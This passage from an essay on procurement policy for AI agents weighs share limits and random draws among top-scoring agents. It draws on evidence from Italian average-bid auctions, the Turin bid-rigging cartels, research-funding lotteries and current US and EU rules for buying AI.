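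A share limit restricts how many buyers may use the same agent. Suppose ten public bodies agree that no agent may serve more than three of them, and decide by lot who picks first. If each takes the best agent still available, their agents score an average of 0.45 standard deviations below the best one, compared with 0.65 if each body picks separately at random from the best five. The limit also guarantees that a fault in one agent affects at most three bodies. With separate random picks, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one agent serves four or more. The limit would have to apply to underlying language models as well as brands.

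Research England, which funds English universities, is introducing a similar cap on funding rather than software. It will limit how much any one institution can receive from a fund for research facilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Research England to close schemes in overhaul of targeted funding*.

### Buyers that compete and buyers that don't

A town council that wants an agent to answer questions about building permits doesn't face rivals the way the accounting firm does. If it draws from the best five agents, residents get a slightly worse service, but hardly anyone will move to the next town because its agent is better. The council can therefore practise restraint alone for as long as its voters accept the worse service.

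Some public bodies do have rivals. Universities compete for students, and armies have to prepare for other armies. Even the council may have to compete if its agent has to bargain with a supplier's agent, as the negotiation experiments showed. But for most public services, restraint doesn't depend on coordination, which mainly helps them to share the cost of inspection and to influence vendors.

Competing firms need their rivals to be bound by the same rule. Suppose nine of the ten accounting firms draw from the best five agents, while the tenth ignores the rule and takes the top performer. With a correlation of 0.7 and a contest sensitivity of 10, the tenth firm gets about 14 per cent of the market and the others average 9.5 per cent each. At a sensitivity of 50, the tenth firm gets about 31 per cent.

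At the lower sensitivity, one outsider therefore does the group little harm, but its own sales rise by about two-fifths, which gives the others a strong reason to leave too. If five firms leave, each of them has about 12 per cent of the market, and each firm still in the group has about 8 per cent. The rule needs enough members to survive. An agreement among competitors not to buy the best agent also carries the same antitrust risk as a similar industry standard.

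A large customer can avoid some of this difficulty by writing the rule into its own contracts. If a retail chain required every supplier of accounting software to choose its sales agent by inspection, rival suppliers would face the same rule without having to agree among themselves. But they could still use the top-performing agent to win other customers.

### What a large buying group can change

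Selection rules also affect what vendors build. Suppose a vendor could spend $1 million tuning its agent to the trial and move it from second place to first. If every buyer takes the top performer, the move earns the vendor an extra $3 million. Buyers who pick at random from the top five are as likely to choose the second-place agent as the first, so the vendor gains nothing from them by moving up. Once such buyers make up more than two-thirds of demand, the tuning costs more than it earns.

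A random draw among the top five vendors weakens competition for first place but doesn't direct vendors' efforts towards what buyers want. If honest improvement costs as much as tuning, a vendor already in the top five no longer profits from either. A vendor in sixth place still has a reason to reach fifth, by tuning or otherwise.

Buyers can get better conduct from suppliers by rewarding it. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) studied a large Italian utility that had awarded contracts on price alone. The utility announced that it would also count suppliers' past performance, as measured by audits. Suppliers' average compliance with the audited parameters then rose from 25 per cent to 90 per cent. This was a large response to one buyer's rule, but suppliers may have neglected things the utility didn't audit.

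Vendors would be unlikely to redesign an agent for a single accounting firm, but they might do so for a group that buys a third of all sales agents, particularly if the group published its inspection criteria well before its next purchase.

### A rule that refused the best offer

The closest real test of such a rule comes from public works in Italy. An unusually low bid for a road repair may be a bargain, or it may come from a firm that will finish late and demand more money. *Average-bid auctions* deal with this risk by automatically rejecting the lowest bids. Until 2006, Italy required them for almost all public works contracts worth less than about €5 million.

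*Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* (Conley and Decarolis, 2016) explains how the rule worked. Each firm offered a discount on a maximum price. Suppose 50 firms offered discounts of 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on, up to 50 per cent.

1. The authority set aside the five lowest and five highest discounts and averaged the rest, which gives 25.5 per cent.
2. It averaged the remaining discounts above 25.5 per cent, which gives 35.5.
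3. The highest discount below this second average won, so the job went to the firm that offered 35 per cent.

In a lowest-price auction, the firm offering 50 per cent would have won.

If every firm can bid only once, theory predicts that none will offer a discount and a lottery will decide the winner. But a firm that secretly controls seven of the 50 bids can offer a tiny discount with one bid and slightly larger discounts with the other six, which pull the average discount just above that of the first bid. On a €300,000 contract, this raises the firm's expected revenue from €42,000 to nearly €300,000.

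In 2008 a court found that eight cartels, made up of 95 firms, had rigged Turin's roadwork auctions between 2000 and 2003. The cartels won 184 of the 276 auctions that Conley and Decarolis examined. Across the region of Piedmont, they made up at most a tenth of the firms in the market but won about 80 per cent of the auctions. Members submitted what they called "supporting bids", which were too extreme to win but moved the average bid towards a partner's.

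The cartels competed with one another, so they probably saved the authorities money compared with an auction in which nobody offered a discount. They hurt the firms outside them, which won less often and at worse prices.

In a later set of northern Italian auctions, the average-bid format attracted 51 bidders per contract and produced a winning discount of 13 per cent, compared with seven bidders and a discount of 29 per cent in lowest-price auctions. The comparison is rough because the contracts came partly from different authorities. The average-bid format also appears to be a poor way to select winners, since Decarolis (2017), in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions*, estimates that it would miss the lowest bidder about two-thirds of the time.

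*Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013) provides a better comparison. The city and county of Turin switched to lowest-price auctions in 2003, after the collusion came to light, while similar authorities had to keep the old format. Decarolis compared how prices and performance changed in the two groups.

| Change after the switch | City of Turin | County of Turin |
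|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the maximum price | Up 12 to 14 points | Up about 8 points |
| Cost overruns, as a share of the maximum price | Up 4 to 7 points | About a third of the city's rise, not statistically significant |
| Delays, as a share of the contract time | Up 19 to 39 points | About a third of the city's rise, not statistically significant |
| Time taken to award the contract | Up 24 to 34 days | Up 35 to 59 days |

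The city got worse performance when it took the best offer, which supports the basic case for restraint. Overruns used up between a third and a half of the initial saving. But the city still paid less than it had under the average-bid rule, so refusing the best offer had cost it money.

The county took longer to check whether low bidders could deliver. If its small overrun estimate is accurate, it kept a net saving of about 6 points, close to the city's 7. The work was also delayed less. Only two authorities switched, so other differences between them may explain part of these results. Still, the county's method is the most promising of the three for a buyer of AI agents, because it considered the best offer first but examined it before accepting.

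The auctions also show that bidders will game any known rule if the contract is worth enough. Bidders moved the average under an average-bid rule, and a vendor could game a random draw by entering more agents. If twelve agents pass and the vendor of one adds nine near-copies of it, that vendor's chance of winning rises from 8 to 48 per cent. A limit of one entry per vendor would help, but Italy already allowed only one bid per firm, and some bidders apparently got around this with shell companies. Even the court could not establish which firms were shells.

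### Lotteries for research grants

Research funders have openly used randomised selection for more than a decade. In a *partial lottery*, reviewers remove weak proposals, and then a draw decides among some or all of the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council among the funders that draw from all proposals above a threshold. The paper objects that this can let a clearly weaker proposal beat a stronger one.

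Some funders rely less on chance. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that panels at the Swiss National Science Foundation used a draw for only 8 of 134 applications.

Germany's Volkswagen Foundation ran one of the best comparisons of the quality of projects chosen by jury and by lottery. From 2017, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round of a programme for risky research. The foundation then drew the same number by lot from all eligible proposals, including the jury's choices. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that 60 per cent of the projects in each group produced publications.

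That is encouraging, but publication is a crude measure of quality and the groups were small. Even if all 183 projects in the programme's history had been split equally between the two groups, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about seven percentage points.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) compared ways for a funder to choose among 10,625 papers that an AI conference had rejected. Papers chosen by average review score ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for later citations than papers drawn at random. The comparison covers only papers with a traceable citation record, and the lottery included weak papers that a real funder would have removed first.

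Wang's difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation. By the formula used earlier for agents, that implies a correlation of only about 0.13 between score and citations among rejected papers. A funder loses little by ignoring a score that weak. An agent's sales trial could easily be more informative, and the buyer would then lose more by using a draw.

Holding a lottery before review can also save work. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German education fund that received 5,792 eligible short outlines in 2024. The fund drew 500 of them, invited full proposals and sent those to reviewers. The researchers estimate that this cost 68 per cent less than reviewing full proposals from the start, mostly because far fewer applicants had to write full proposals. A buyer could draw five of the twenty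 agents and inspect only those, though it would then choose from a smaller pool.

People accept these lotteries fairly well, particularly when experts have screened the candidates. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that the Volkswagen Foundation received no complaints from applicants and that the doubters on its jury came to accept the lottery. Wang reports that applicants to a New Zealand scheme favoured random selection by about two to one in a survey by Liu, Choy and colleagues, *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020). Luebber and colleagues found a more even split, with 49.6 per cent of applicants preferring the lottery and 47.8 per cent the conventional method. Only about a quarter thought the lottery would fund better projects.

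A lottery can also attract more entries. The British Academy used to receive about 600 applications a round for its small grants and now receives more than 1,100, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). About 60 per cent pass the quality threshold. The academy has extended the lottery trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the funded research will turn out.

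*Sceptics and champions*, by Davies and Ingram, describes a small trial at the University of Leeds in which staff generated the random order themselves and would have drawn again if the result had favoured a privileged group. Their motive was fairness, and they never needed a second draw. But the freedom to redraw leaves the result open to doubt, so an industry standard has to rule out repeated draws.

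Research funders resemble the town council more than the accounting firm, because they don't lose customers to a funder that takes only the highest-ranked proposals. Their lotteries show that an institution can use randomised selection for years and keep people's trust, but not that it can do so while competing with a maximising rival. A funder also makes many awards, so its good and bad luck partly cancel out, whereas a council that draws one agent must keep it until the next purchase.

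### Public rules for buying AI in late 2026

None of the main public rules for buying AI directs buyers to avoid the top-scoring system, and some encourage them to choose it. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, directs most US federal agencies to seek "state-of-the-art AI capabilities" and to use competition to get the best products at lower cost. The memo doesn't cover national security systems.

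Parts of the memo would still help a restrained agency. OMB asks agencies to test products, where they can, in conditions close to real use, which should expose some agents that do well only on benchmarks. It also warns agencies against depending on a single vendor, which could support a share limit, although OMB sets none.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, added a contract clause for large language models on 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors must give the government reasonable means of human oversight, provide a summary of the steps a system records, and report security incidents within 72 hours. They can't train models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it.

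These terms, like FedRAMP's security reviews, restrict what an agency can buy but let it choose among the products that comply. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) mentions an executive order that does the same by limiting agencies to models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA's own clause calls only for reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

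The clause also does little to bring competing firms under a common rule. It generally doesn't apply to models that a contractor uses only in its own back office, so two software companies bidding for a federal contract can each choose their internal agents however they like.

Shared templates work in a similar way. The GovAI Coalition, a group made up mostly of American state and local governments, offers its members a fact sheet for vendors to complete and a standard vendor agreement. The EU's model clauses for AI contracts cover matters such as risk management, data and human oversight. Both can give a buyer the information it needs to choose by process, but neither requires a draw, a cap on the score's weight or a share limit.

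A public buyer's use of a random draw might also conflict with general procurement law. The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires public bodies to award contracts to the most economically advantageous tender. They can count quality as well as price, so they should be able to cap the weight of a benchmark score. Drawing at random from the best five would be much harder to justify, unless the test could not distinguish between them.

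The directive also requires buyers to ask for an explanation when a price looks abnormally low, much as the County of Turin checked its low bidders. A council could similarly ask a vendor to explain why its agent scores far above the rest, and reject the agent if the vendor can't.
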